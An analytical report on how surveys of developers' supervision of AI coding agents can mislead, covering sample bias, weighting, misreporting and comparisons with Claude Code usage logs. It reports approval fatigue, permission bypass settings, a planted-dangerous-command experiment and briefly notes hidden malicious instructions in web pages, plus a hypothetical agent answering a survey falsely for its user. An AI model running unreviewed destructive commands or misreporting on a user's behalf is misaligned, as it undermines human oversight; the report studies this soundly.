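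It helps to know how many people ignored a survey invitation. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), researchers surveyed developers at Microsoft in August 2026 and got 355 responses, a response rate of 8.9%. Of those who answered, 89% said AI helped them a lot or quite a bit in their daily work. If nobody who ignored the invitation found AI helpful, the true share among everyone invited would be about 8%. This is very unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule it out. Stack Overflow can't calculate a response rate because it doesn't know how many people saw its invitation.

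### Why a larger sample doesn't help

As an invented example, suppose 10% of developers are agent enthusiasts, but they make up 40% of a survey's respondents because they are keener to take part. Suppose also that 30% of enthusiasts run agents unattended, compared with 5% of other developers.

| Group | Share of all developers | Share of respondents | Run agents unattended | Adds to the true figure | Adds to the survey's figure |
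|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 10% | 40% | 30% | 3 points | 12 points |
| Everyone else | 90% | 60% | 5% | 4.5 points | 3 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 7.5% | 15% |

The survey's result is 15%, twice the true figure, even though everyone answered honestly. Recruiting more people in the same way would not change the result, because the proportion of enthusiasts in the sample would stay the same.

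The margin of error does not account for this. It measures how far a result is likely to be from the truth because of chance in who was sampled. For a percentage near 50, at the usual 95% confidence level, it is about 98 points divided by the square root of the number of respondents. It is about 7 points either way for the 199 people in Burk's survey of agentic coders, and about 3 points for the 1,100 in Stack Overflow's pulse survey. In the invented survey, the 15% would have a margin of about two points with 1,000 respondents and about a fifth of a point with 100,000, so neither range would include 7.5%.

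The margin-of-error formula assumes random sampling, so for an opt-in survey it leaves out the error that comes from who volunteers. The polling organization Pew Research Center starts by treating everyone in an opt-in sample as equally likely to have taken part, because the real probabilities are unknown. A margin of error calculated that way is best read as the minimum uncertainty in the result.

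### Which way the sample leans

The clearest evidence that people interested in a technology are more likely to answer surveys about it concerns chatbots, not agents. For *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,906 adults in Italy through social media, messaging apps, mailing lists and newspapers. Of these, 80.4% had used an AI chatbot in the previous 12 months. Weighting the answers to match Italy's population by gender, age and geography lowered the figure only to 80.1%.

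The official figure for the same country and year is 20%. It comes from Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), which draws on a household survey of people aged 16 to 74 and counts those who had used generative AI in the previous three months. The shorter period explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Education explains some too, because 69% of the volunteers were graduates, compared with 15% of Italians. Adjusting the published counts for education alone would still leave about 73% using chatbots. The best predictor of chatbot use among the volunteers was experience with older language tools such as voice assistants, and the weights didn't account for that.

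GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) compares two ways of recruiting for the same panel. GESIS, a German social science institute, recruited 1,768 people through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and another 800 through a survey with a random sample. At the end of 2023, the share who regularly used ChatGPT was twice as high among those recruited through advertisements. The average relative difference between the two groups was 37% for ChatGPT use but only 15% for opinions about AI. If the same holds for developers, self-selection will bias answers about what people do with agents more than answers about what they think of them.

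Opt-in samples can also differ widely from one another. EMI Research Solutions, a market research firm, found that 55% of people in one commercial panel used ChatGPT, and 26% in another. The firm uses this result to argue for blending panels, but blending two skewed samples brings the estimate closer to the truth only if they are skewed in opposite directions or one of them is nearly right.

The wording of an invitation can also attract enthusiasts. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), researchers advertised a questionnaire on "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes" and later suspected that the title had drawn people who already knew the technology well. Stack Overflow's general survey has less of this problem than a survey with "AI" or "agents" in its name.

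A sample can also lean the other way, with too many people who dislike AI or too few who rely on it. The evidence for this is thinner and mostly indirect. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, began an experiment in which developers were to do about half of their tasks without AI. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to work that way, and METR (2026) concluded that it was probably missing the most active adopters. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The same people might be willing to answer a survey, since that wouldn't require them to give up AI.

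Stack Overflow's survey may miss heavy users of AI, because developers who take their questions to an agent have less reason to visit the site and so are less likely to see the invitation. People who dislike AI may also see the survey as a chance to be heard. In another study that Ryan and colleagues describe, some participants swore at the researchers or typed gibberish, so hostility doesn't always stop people from responding.

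In the invented example, the true figure is 7.5%. If so many critics responded that enthusiasts made up only 2% of the sample, the survey would give 5.5%, and with no enthusiasts at all it would give 5%. With too many enthusiasts, it could give as much as 30%. A skewed sample can therefore overstate an uncommon habit by much more than it can understate it.

Critics lower the share of respondents who use agents, but many of them will never see a follow-up question about supervision, which usually goes only to agent users. The critics who do answer it are probably reluctant users, perhaps following an employer's instructions, and may watch their agents more closely than most.

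JetBrains' weighted survey found far more weekly agent users than Stack Overflow's pulse survey. The two surveys asked different questions, but the gap suggests that enthusiasts don't dominate Stack Overflow's sample.

### How JetBrains corrects its sample

JetBrains calls its 2026 survey globally representative. The survey used the regional quotas and weights described earlier, and the company set each region's quota of responses in proportion to the number of developers it estimates work there.

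JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025) explains how the company did the weighting a year earlier, with 24,534 respondents. It began by removing suspicious entries, such as those from people who claimed to be under 21 with more than 16 years of professional experience. As a baseline it took the people who had come through social media advertisements or personal referrals, since they were less likely than its newsletter readers to be customers. It adjusted this group in three stages:

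1. It weighted respondents in 19 regions to match its estimates of how many professional developers each region has.
2. It set the share of students and unemployed people at 17% in every country, the only estimate it had.
3. It calculated what share of this weighted group used each of more than 30 programming languages, used JetBrains products or had never heard of the company. It then added the respondents from its own channels and from advertisements aimed at users of particular languages, and chose new weights so that the whole sample matched those shares.

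JetBrains also kept the weights as even as possible. If one respondent in a small group counts for fifty others, that person's opinion can move the result. Because its customers might be more willing to finish the survey, JetBrains multiplied their share by 0.9, but it didn't explain why it chose that number.

This kind of weighting can correct a sample with too many Germans or Python programmers, but its accuracy depends on population figures, some of which are rough. In early 2025, JetBrains (2025) put the number of professional developers worldwide at 19.6 million, up from 13.4 million under its previous method. Changes to the method account for much of the rise. For countries without data, JetBrains estimates the number from the density of developers elsewhere in the region, deliberately using a low value.

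The shares for languages and products come from JetBrains' own baseline group, so they aren't independent population figures either. Many people in that group had clicked on an advertisement, as had the GESIS recruits who were twice as likely to use ChatGPT regularly. The weighting makes the rest of the sample look more like the baseline group, so if that group is unusually keen on AI, the final result will probably be skewed toward AI enthusiasts too.

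Nobody has a figure for the share of developers who are enthusiastic about agents, so organisers can't calculate weights to correct for having too many enthusiasts in a sample. If an organiser knew that enthusiasts were 10% of developers but 40% of the sample, they could weight each enthusiast by 0.25 and everyone else by 1.5. The invented survey would then give the correct 7.5%, although 1,000 respondents would be only about as precise as 730 equally weighted ones. Weighting by region and language would leave the estimate at 15% if enthusiasts were 40% of respondents in every region and among users of every language. Multiplying the enthusiasts' share by 0.9, as JetBrains does for its customers, would lower the estimate only to 14%.

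Eagerness about agents is partly linked to traits that JetBrains measures. Developers who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript report that agents write 54% to 55% of their code, well above average, and East Asian developers are also heavy users. If the sample has too many of these developers, weighting will remove that part of the bias. It can't remove the bias that arises when a TypeScript programmer who loves talking about agents takes the survey and another in the same city ignores it.

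### Respondents who leave partway

People also select themselves within a survey. Stack Overflow's 2026 survey had 30,903 responses, but Stack Overflow publishes much smaller numbers for individual questions.

| Question | Answers | Share of 30,903 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the respondent's organisation | 21,115 | 68% |
| Satisfaction at work | 18,876 | 61% |
| Attitude to using AI tools | 14,428 | 47% |
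| Trust in the output of AI tools or agents | 14,304 | 46% |

Survey researchers call a missing answer to a single question item non-response. There are at least three reasons for it here. Stack Overflow may not have shown the trust question to people who don't use AI, but they are 17% of respondents and would account for only about 5,300 of the 16,600 missing answers. Others skipped the question or gave up before reaching it, which is plausible in a survey of 103 questions.

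How much missing answers matter depends on why they are missing. JetBrains had 585 questions in 2025, too many for one person, so it showed people only the sections relevant to them and partly randomised the questions and sections they got. Random gaps do little harm, because the people who see a question resemble those who don't. Gaps that come from respondents' own choices can bias the results, because people who find AI interesting have more reason to keep going through a survey that asks a lot about it. In a discussion of Stack Overflow's 2026 survey on a forum for users of the programming language Elixir, one person wrote that they had got through about two thirds of it and found only questions about AI. They hadn't finished it, but were willing to go back if it also covered programming languages.

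Such losses can enlarge a skew that already exists. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of the enthusiasts who start the survey reach the question on unattended agents, but only 37% of everyone else does. About 46% of respondents then answer it, as with Stack Overflow's trust question. Enthusiasts are 40% of those who start but about 52% of those who answer, so the survey's estimate of how many people run agents unattended rises from 15% to 18%. The same 46% could answer if enthusiasts were no more persistent than everyone else, so the count of answers can't show whether the skew grew.

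### What the sponsor brings in

The organisation behind a survey affects who takes it, partly because companies such as JetBrains and Sonar recruit through their own channels. Rewards attract other people, including some who don't care about the subject. In 2025, for example, JetBrains offered respondents the chance to win a MacBook Pro.

Respondents can have an interest in a survey's results. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) invites people to share the link widely and tells them that organisations "make real decisions based on these results", which gives fans of a product a reason to take part and recruit friends. The Elixir forum has discussed the survey every year since 2018, and one person who abandoned the survey had wanted to finish it to represent Elixir. Users of a coding agent could organise in the same way, which would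 raise that agent's share even if everyone answered truthfully.

Sponsors also choose the questions. Another Elixir programmer estimated that a third of Stack Overflow's survey was market research for an AI product the company apparently wants to build, and complained that respondents couldn't say they avoid AI because of its quality. This is one irritated respondent's opinion, but leaving out that answer could lead critics of AI to quit the survey halfway through. Funding also matters in research on survey methods. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) recommends panels recruited by random sampling and makes a sound case for them, but NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, runs such a panel itself.

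### Answers written by AI

Stack Overflow's joke about "human developers only" refers to a real risk. NORC cites industry estimates that 15% to 30% of market research responses are fraudulent, and some case studies found far more. These figures include people who lie about who they are, so they don't measure how many answers were written by AI. In one study NORC reviewed, 34% of active survey participants said they had used a language model for help with open-ended questions. Such help should matter less for questions about agents, which people mostly answer by ticking boxes.

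Tests of coding knowledge no longer keep impostors out. Ryan and colleagues gave five free AI models six questions that researchers often use to check that respondents are programmers. All five solved five of the questions, and three solved the sixth. Money seems to be the main attraction for cheats. In one developer survey that offered a chance to win a voucher, the researchers kept only 331 of 800 responses. Ryan and colleagues' own unpaid survey had 1,048 respondents, and after close inspection they judged only 12, about 1%, to be invalid. But that survey closed in January 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the 1% may be out of date.

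More recent evidence doesn't suggest that bots are widespread. Gasior (2026), in *Searching for survey bots*, gave 200 American panel members tasks that people find easy and AI models usually fail, such as an altered optical illusion. Gasior estimated that no more than 2% to 3% of them were bots, and suspected that the real number was lower. The estimate excludes 109 respondents whom the usual quality checks had already removed. Gasior also works for Conjointly, a survey company that benefits from a low number. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes two researchers who also consider careless people a bigger problem than bots.

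None of these estimates comes from a survey about agents. Stack Overflow doesn't appear to pay its respondents, so people who fake survey answers for money have little reason to fill out its long questionnaire. JetBrains offers prizes, which give them slightly more incentive. In both surveys, bots probably cause less error than self-selection.

Developers could cause a different problem, which *Who Answered This Survey?*, an essay on opinion research, calls delegation. A person starts a survey, gets bored and has an agent in the browser finish it. The respondent is real, so the usual fraud checks may find nothing wrong. Developers who use agents all day are unusually able to do this, and those who leave agents alone most often are probably the most likely to try it. Unless they check the form before it is submitted, they have let an agent complete a task without intervening, yet the agent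 may have answered "Never" when asked how often they do so.

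## Judging whether people describe their own behaviour accurately

A developer who fills in the survey herself can still misreport her own habits. She may shade an answer to look careful or up to date. She may also be sincerely mistaken, because she remembers some sessions better than others or has to give one answer for many kinds of task. These errors can make people sound more careful than they are, but several make them sound less careful.

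### Looking careful and looking up to date

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Programmers learn early that someone should read code before it goes live, so a developer who reads her agent's changes four times out of five may find it easy to answer "always" on a survey.

The temptation is probably greater when the employer is asking. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in one software organisation, acknowledges that people may have answered sensitive questions differently because the organisation commissioned the study and the interviewer was on its staff. Its question about AI policy included the answer "Yes, and follows it" but had no answer for people who knew the policy and didn't follow it.

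People can also overstate how much they leave to agents because they want to look good. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company's AI mandate, cites news reports that Shopify's chief executive told staff to prove AI couldn't do a job before asking for more people, and that Coinbase's chief executive fired engineers who wouldn't use AI. An engineer at a company like these, asked how often her agents finish tasks without her, may well think "often" is the safe answer. One respondent to the survey in Wu, Wermke and colleagues' *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) complained that AI made more work than it saved, but that developers there were "very pressured to use it".

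The one direct attempt to measure this bias in answers about AI use is *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), for which Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students how much they and their peers used AI. Asking about peers is called indirect questioning, and researchers use it because people may say about others what they won't say about themselves. According to the University of Chicago, about 60% of the students reported using AI, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90%. The two figures should roughly agree, since every student is also somebody's peer. When the researchers asked undergraduates to explain the gap, most pointed to shame and to worries about seeming incompetent.

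The researchers had no record of what the students did, so they can't tell how much of the 30-point gap comes from hiding. Students may overestimate their peers' use, since a classmate who talks about ChatGPT is easier to notice than one who never opens it. Other students' explanations for the gap are opinions and may also be wrong. Still, some hiding seems likely, given how readily students named shame as the reason. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, adds that people want to look good to themselves as well as to others. If so, an anonymous form removes only part of the pressure to hide.

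The answer that makes a respondent look good depends on the audience. In Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host suggested that people may exaggerate their AI use in workplaces where employers want it, and Imas agreed that context matters. Neither had figures for this. A survey by METR (2026) may show a similar effect. It asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work, and METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR's tentative explanation is that its staff know about its earlier research, in which developers overestimated the benefit. They may also have overcorrected, since a high answer would be a little embarrassing at METR.

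### Remembering ordinary sessions

A developer asked about the past month will easily recall the night her agent rebuilt the whole checkout, or the afternoon it deleted a folder. She is less likely to recall the thirty sessions in which she glanced at a few changes and moved on. She may report more autonomy than she usually allows if the rebuild comes to mind first, or describe the caution she practised for a week after the deletion if that does.

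The most thorough test of how well people report their own use of technology concerns phones and social media. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 44 studies that had both self-reports and logs of use, with about 52,000 participants in all. The correlation between the two was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Self-reports therefore account for only about 14% of the variation in logged use (0.38 squared), and they separate heavy users from light ones only roughly.

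Parry and colleagues also compared average reports with average logs. The reported average was within 5% of the logged one in only three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so the errors had no consistent direction. These results don't show what share of people report accurately, because they compare averages for whole groups. Individual reports are probably further off than the averages, since one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

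According to Parry and colleagues, people find it especially hard to recall things they do often and in the middle of other activities. Answering permission prompts is a good example, since someone who gets a hundred an hour, as Ghani did, won't remember each one. A developer probably knows whether she has ever left an agent running overnight, because that is rare and involves a decision. Surveys should therefore measure whether people have done something unusual more accurately than how often they do something routine.

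Working with several agents also makes it harder to keep track of time. Some developers in METR's later experiment said they struggled to report how long a task took because they did unrelated work while waiting for the agent. In METR's 2026 survey, the most common sign of unreliable data was that a person's activities added up to at least 150% of their working time, even using the lowest figure in each range they chose.

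Sometimes users can't remember choosing how closely to supervise an agent because they never made that choice. A developer who didn't notice that Claude Code's starting mode had changed may still think she approves each action.

### Averaging over different tasks

Developers supervise some work closely and other work hardly at all. In interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of how AI assistants affect developers' attention to security, several developers said they review production code more strictly than internal or experimental code.

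Suppose a developer gives her agent 50 tasks in a month. She reads every line of code for the five that change a live shop, and none for the other 45, which are private experiments. If a survey asks how often she reviews the agent's code, "rarely" is correct by number of tasks, but "usually" may feel more honest because the five tasks are the ones that matter to her. Two developers with the same habits could therefore truthfully give different answers.

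Wu and colleagues' data show how much detail is lost when people give a single answer about autonomy. They asked 203 users of coding agents to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in each of 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. For testing, 53% chose 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning. Wu and colleagues emphasise that autonomy depends more on the developer than on the activity, which explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings. Differences in how much autonomy people gave overall explained about 28%.

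The other 70% matters more for survey design. It includes developers who leave testing to agents but do the planning themselves, and others who do the reverse. It also includes measurement error, which the survey can't separate from these differences. But a question about "your agents" in general would lose all the differences between activities.

### Approving out of habit

A developer can approve every action an agent takes without paying attention to any. After thirty harmless requests to run the tests, she may start approving commands before reading them. Because she still answered every prompt, she may remember supervising the agent closely.

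Wu and colleagues asked respondents how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. The types included reading files that contain passwords and running destructive commands. Depending on the type, between 21% and 36% said often or very often, and 64% said so for at least one type. The 64% is higher partly because each respondent answered for seven types. Wu and colleagues note that approving without a close look can be reasonable when the action is familiar.

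Respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful about its actions. Of these respondents, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. In the same survey, 63% of all respondents said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 64% often approved some type of action without close review. At least a quarter therefore did both, though they may have skipped close review only for harmless actions. Most surveys ask whether people require approval, but not whether they look at what they approve.

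Of the respondents, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, yet 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write. At least a fifth must have said both, so for them careful review probably doesn't mean reading every line. Scientists who program also have a broad idea of checking. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classifies their accounts of how they had verified AI-written code. In 53% of cases they ran it to see whether it worked without errors, and in 19% they read it.

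Accepting an agent's work may also feel productive in itself. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of these tools, notes that developers in earlier surveys who accepted more AI suggestions generally reported feeling more productive and satisfied. It adds that what developers report may not match what they ship.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

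The best-known comparison of developers' beliefs with their results is METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

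The table gives the change in completion time when developers could use AI. A minus sign means they were faster. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Estimate | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured in the trial, February–June 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
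| Later experiment, developers from the first trial | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Later experiment, newly recruited developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but the trial found that it took 119. Doing the work barely changed their estimate of the time saved, which went from 24% to 20%.

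The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long they had spent on each task, typically with a screen recording as a check. The trial compares two kinds of self-report: times for individual tasks and one overall impression at the end. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would be long, with forecasts that correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, but they were wrong about how AI affected their speed. This is a reason for surveys to ask about a particular recent task rather than about AI's effect in general. Becker and colleagues didn't fully trust the task reports either. For a detailed analysis of how developers spent their time, they dropped any task whose reported time was more than 20% off the recording.

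METR's later experiment, which began in August 2025, included 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. Both of its estimates suggest that AI sped up work, but both ranges include no effect. METR calls the data very weak evidence because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. It also believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. METR measured the 19% slowdown among experienced developers working on familiar projects with the tools of early 2025, so it is little guide to how fast developers work with agents now.

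People may still misjudge the size of the effect even if its direction has changed. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, although two of the questions should have produced nearly the same answer. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the three questions. METR could see published work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

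The trial measured speed, not supervision. Remembering whether you read a change should be easier than estimating how long a task would have taken without AI, which requires imagining something that never happened. The 39-point gap is therefore not a good estimate of the error in answers about review. The trial does show that experienced professionals can finish weeks of work with a confident but wrong impression of it.

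### Comparing what reviewers said with where they looked

An eye-tracking experiment comes closer to supervision. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software professionals review four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one. Afterwards they interviewed everyone about how they had reviewed the code.

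Twenty of the 32 participants said they approached labelled and unlabelled code the same way. On average, though, participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a passage of 25 lines, but made little difference for very short passages.

Many participants also said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues measured thoroughness by how far the eyes jump between resting points, because careful readers make shorter jumps. Participants spent more time on the labelled code, but the label didn't change the length of their jumps, so they didn't read more closely, at least by this measure. The researchers also found no gaze pattern that separated participants who said they had changed their criteria from those who said they hadn't.

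People who claimed to read AI code more thoroughly overstated their care, while some who said the label changed nothing understated theirs. One test manager reported paying little attention to AI-labelled code unless there was time to spare, but spent longer on the two labelled files than on the two unlabelled ones.

The study has limits as a test of honesty. Khojah and colleagues report averages, not how many people's answers were wrong. Someone can also look at a line without understanding it, so neither measure shows how good the review was. All the participants knew that a device was tracking their eyes, and the files were far shorter than what an agent can produce in an afternoon. Still, this is the only study described here that compares professionals' own accounts of a review with a measurement of the same review.

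Studies of editor logs cover much longer periods, but they tend to compare groups. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines two years of logs from 800 developers, half of them AI users, with a survey of 62 professionals who had used AI for coding. Most of the researchers work at JetBrains. The survey respondents thought that AI had made them more productive and had changed little else about how they worked. In the logs, AI users wrote much more code, but also deleted much more and switched between contexts more often.

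The difference between the survey answers and the logs may not mean that people miss gradual changes in their own habits. The survey respondents weren't the people in the logs, and only 67 of the 1,231 developers invited completed the survey. "Context switching" can also mean changing projects to a respondent, whereas a log may count every move to another window. Sergeyuk and colleagues also say that the two sources measure different things. If people do miss gradual changes, the same would apply to supervision, and a developer who approves slightly more each week may never notice when she stopped reading what she approves.

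*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, makes a similar comparison between DORA's 2025 survey, in which most people felt that AI had boosted their work, and records from the analytics company Faros AI, in which the time taken to review pull requests rose steeply. Both can be right, because the person who feels faster is often not the one who has to review the extra code. People reporting on their own work may leave out the work it creates for colleagues.

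### Which way answers about supervision are wrong

No study has turned up that measures social desirability bias in answers about supervising agents, or that compares individual developers' answers about approvals or unattended runs with logs from their own agents, although such studies may exist. Wu and colleagues list social desirability bias as a possible problem and tried to reduce it by keeping the survey anonymous and storing email addresses separately. METR's 2026 survey asked people what permissions they give AI and how they review its work, but METR hasn't yet analysed the answers.

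People probably overstate how carefully they review code, because their profession strongly expects careful review and they gain nothing by admitting to less. In Sonar's survey, 48% completely agreed that they always check AI code, and that figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

There is less reason to think developers hide careless approvals. In Wu and colleagues' survey, the developers with the most reason to hide approving actions without close review reported doing it more than others did. The 65 who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could hurt people or stop operations, reported more of it for six of the seven types of action. Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't.

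Wu and colleagues suggest that these developers may watch the agent's output instead of studying each request. Alternatively, knowing about the risks may make people better at noticing their own lapses, in which case the 43% would be the less accurate figure. A survey can't show which explanation is right, because it records only what people admit to doing.

Efforts to get honest answers can also backfire. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on social desirability bias in many fields, warns that common remedies can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. For example, if a survey repeatedly promises to keep her answer secret, a developer who has never thought of auto-approve as shameful might start to wonder whether it is.

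Careless mistakes alone would distort survey figures for unattended runs. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of developers leave agents running unattended, and that 5% of people tick the wrong box whatever their habits. The survey would report 9.5%, almost twice the true figure, made up of 4.75% who do it and say so and 4.75% who don't do it but ticked the wrong box. If four in ten of those who leave agents unattended also hid it on purpose, the survey would still report 7.6%.

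The same mistakes would lower the figure for a common habit. If 90% of developers reviewed their agents' code, the survey would show 86%. Random errors therefore make developers look less careful than they are on both questions, while the wish to look careful has the opposite effect. In Stack Overflow's poll, only 6% of answers described leaving agents alone for long periods, so a few people misreading the five options could account for much of that figure.

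## Comparing survey answers with usage logs

In February and August 2026, Anthropic published log figures on how people supervise Claude Code. The August figures show that a quarter of sessions start with permission prompts turned off, while Stack Overflow's April survey found that 60% of agent users rarely or never let agents finish tasks without intervening. Most of the apparent conflict disappears after converting one figure into the other, because the first counts sessions and the second counts users.

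### Sessions and turns in the February study

For the February study, Anthropic analysed interactive Claude Code sessions, in which a person types requests, using a tool that keeps its staff from reading individual conversations. Among people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets Claude work without manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. The share was more than 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

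To reach 750 sessions by the time the study came out, users in this group must have averaged at least five a day since signing up. Such heavy users may have auto-approved a lot from their first week. The rise from 20% to 40% is therefore partly a comparison of different people, and a typical newcomer's habits may change less than that.

In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and new users tend to give the agent smaller tasks.

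The 6% of agent users who told Stack Overflow that they leave agents to work for long periods could account for one turn in a thousand being very long. The 6% is a share of people, and most of their turns may also be short. If each of them had one very long turn in every 60 and nobody else had any, very long turns would make up 0.1% of the total (0.06 ÷ 60), or one in a thousand. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, puts a typical session at about four turns, so each of these people would need only one very long turn in every 15 sessions.

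The February study also covered agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. For these agents, it analyzed individual tool calls, such as running one command or sending one message. Claude classified 73% of the calls as having a human in the loop in some way. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because its checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

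### Prompts, plans and settings in the August figures

The August figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex and read plans more carefully.

However, rejecting a plan doesn't mean the same thing as rejecting a command. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling Claude what to change. A developer who asks for changes twice and accepts the third version has rejected two of three plans, even though she was happy to go ahead in the end. A developer who rejects a command usually doesn't want it to run.

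People seem to take more interest in plans than in commands. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic estimated that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each request led to about ten actions on average, and someone who sees her job as choosing the approach has little reason to study each one.

A high approval rate also doesn't prove that nobody is reading. If two commands in a hundred deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. OpenAI reports that the automated reviewer in Codex, which isn't subject to fatigue, approves around 99% of the requests it checks. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. The rise to 97% could reflect more clicking by habit, but it could also mean that newer models propose fewer bad commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto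 mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate is consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it.

Anthropic also counted settings, and reported in August that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. It also found that 62% of users have either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command (an instruction typed into the computer's terminal). The 62% combines very different habits, because "don't ask again" covers only one command in one project. It includes developers who clicked it once for a test suite and developers who haven't been asked for approval in months.

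As of June, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone with a rule has one that lets nearly anything through. If they are shares of users with a rule, about half do. Either way, a user in Manual mode with a rule like this may see few prompts, so the 25% of sessions in bypass mode understates how often Claude Code works without asking.

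### The planted dangerous command

The best evidence on whether people read permission prompts comes from an experiment in Anthropic's August post. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, which took place in a purpose-built environment, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

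The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command the tester had approved, and in six the tester refused one the classifier would have allowed. That leaves 137 cases in which both stopped the command and 110 in which neither did.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that approval fatigue would produce. But even near the start, before they had much chance to tire, five in six testers approved the command. Some may not have read it, and others may have read it without seeing the danger. Some may not have cared because the computer and the code weren't theirs, although knowing that someone was evaluating them gave them a reason to be careful. It's hard to say which of these last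 two effects was stronger.

The post is a little unclear about who took part, describing them as professional testers in the text but as developers in a chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison finds the basic result easy to believe, because asking people to click "OK" every few steps was never likely to make them safe. He is more doubtful about Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, and wants independent confirmation of it.

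The 13.6% is the chance that a tester refused one planted command, not the share of developers who supervise their agents. A developer who misses a bad command may still notice the damage when she looks at the result.

### Converting between people, sessions and prompts

Survey results are shares of people, while the 25% in bypass mode is a share of sessions. The two can differ when some people run more sessions than others. Suppose 10% of developers always bypass prompts, and each runs three times as many sessions as any other developer. The table shows a month of sessions for 100 developers in this example.

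| Group | Developers | Sessions each | Total sessions | Prompts per session | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bypass prompts | 10 | 30 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Never bypass prompts | 90 | 10 | 900 | 20 | 18,000 |
| Everyone | 100 | | 1,200 | | 18,000 |

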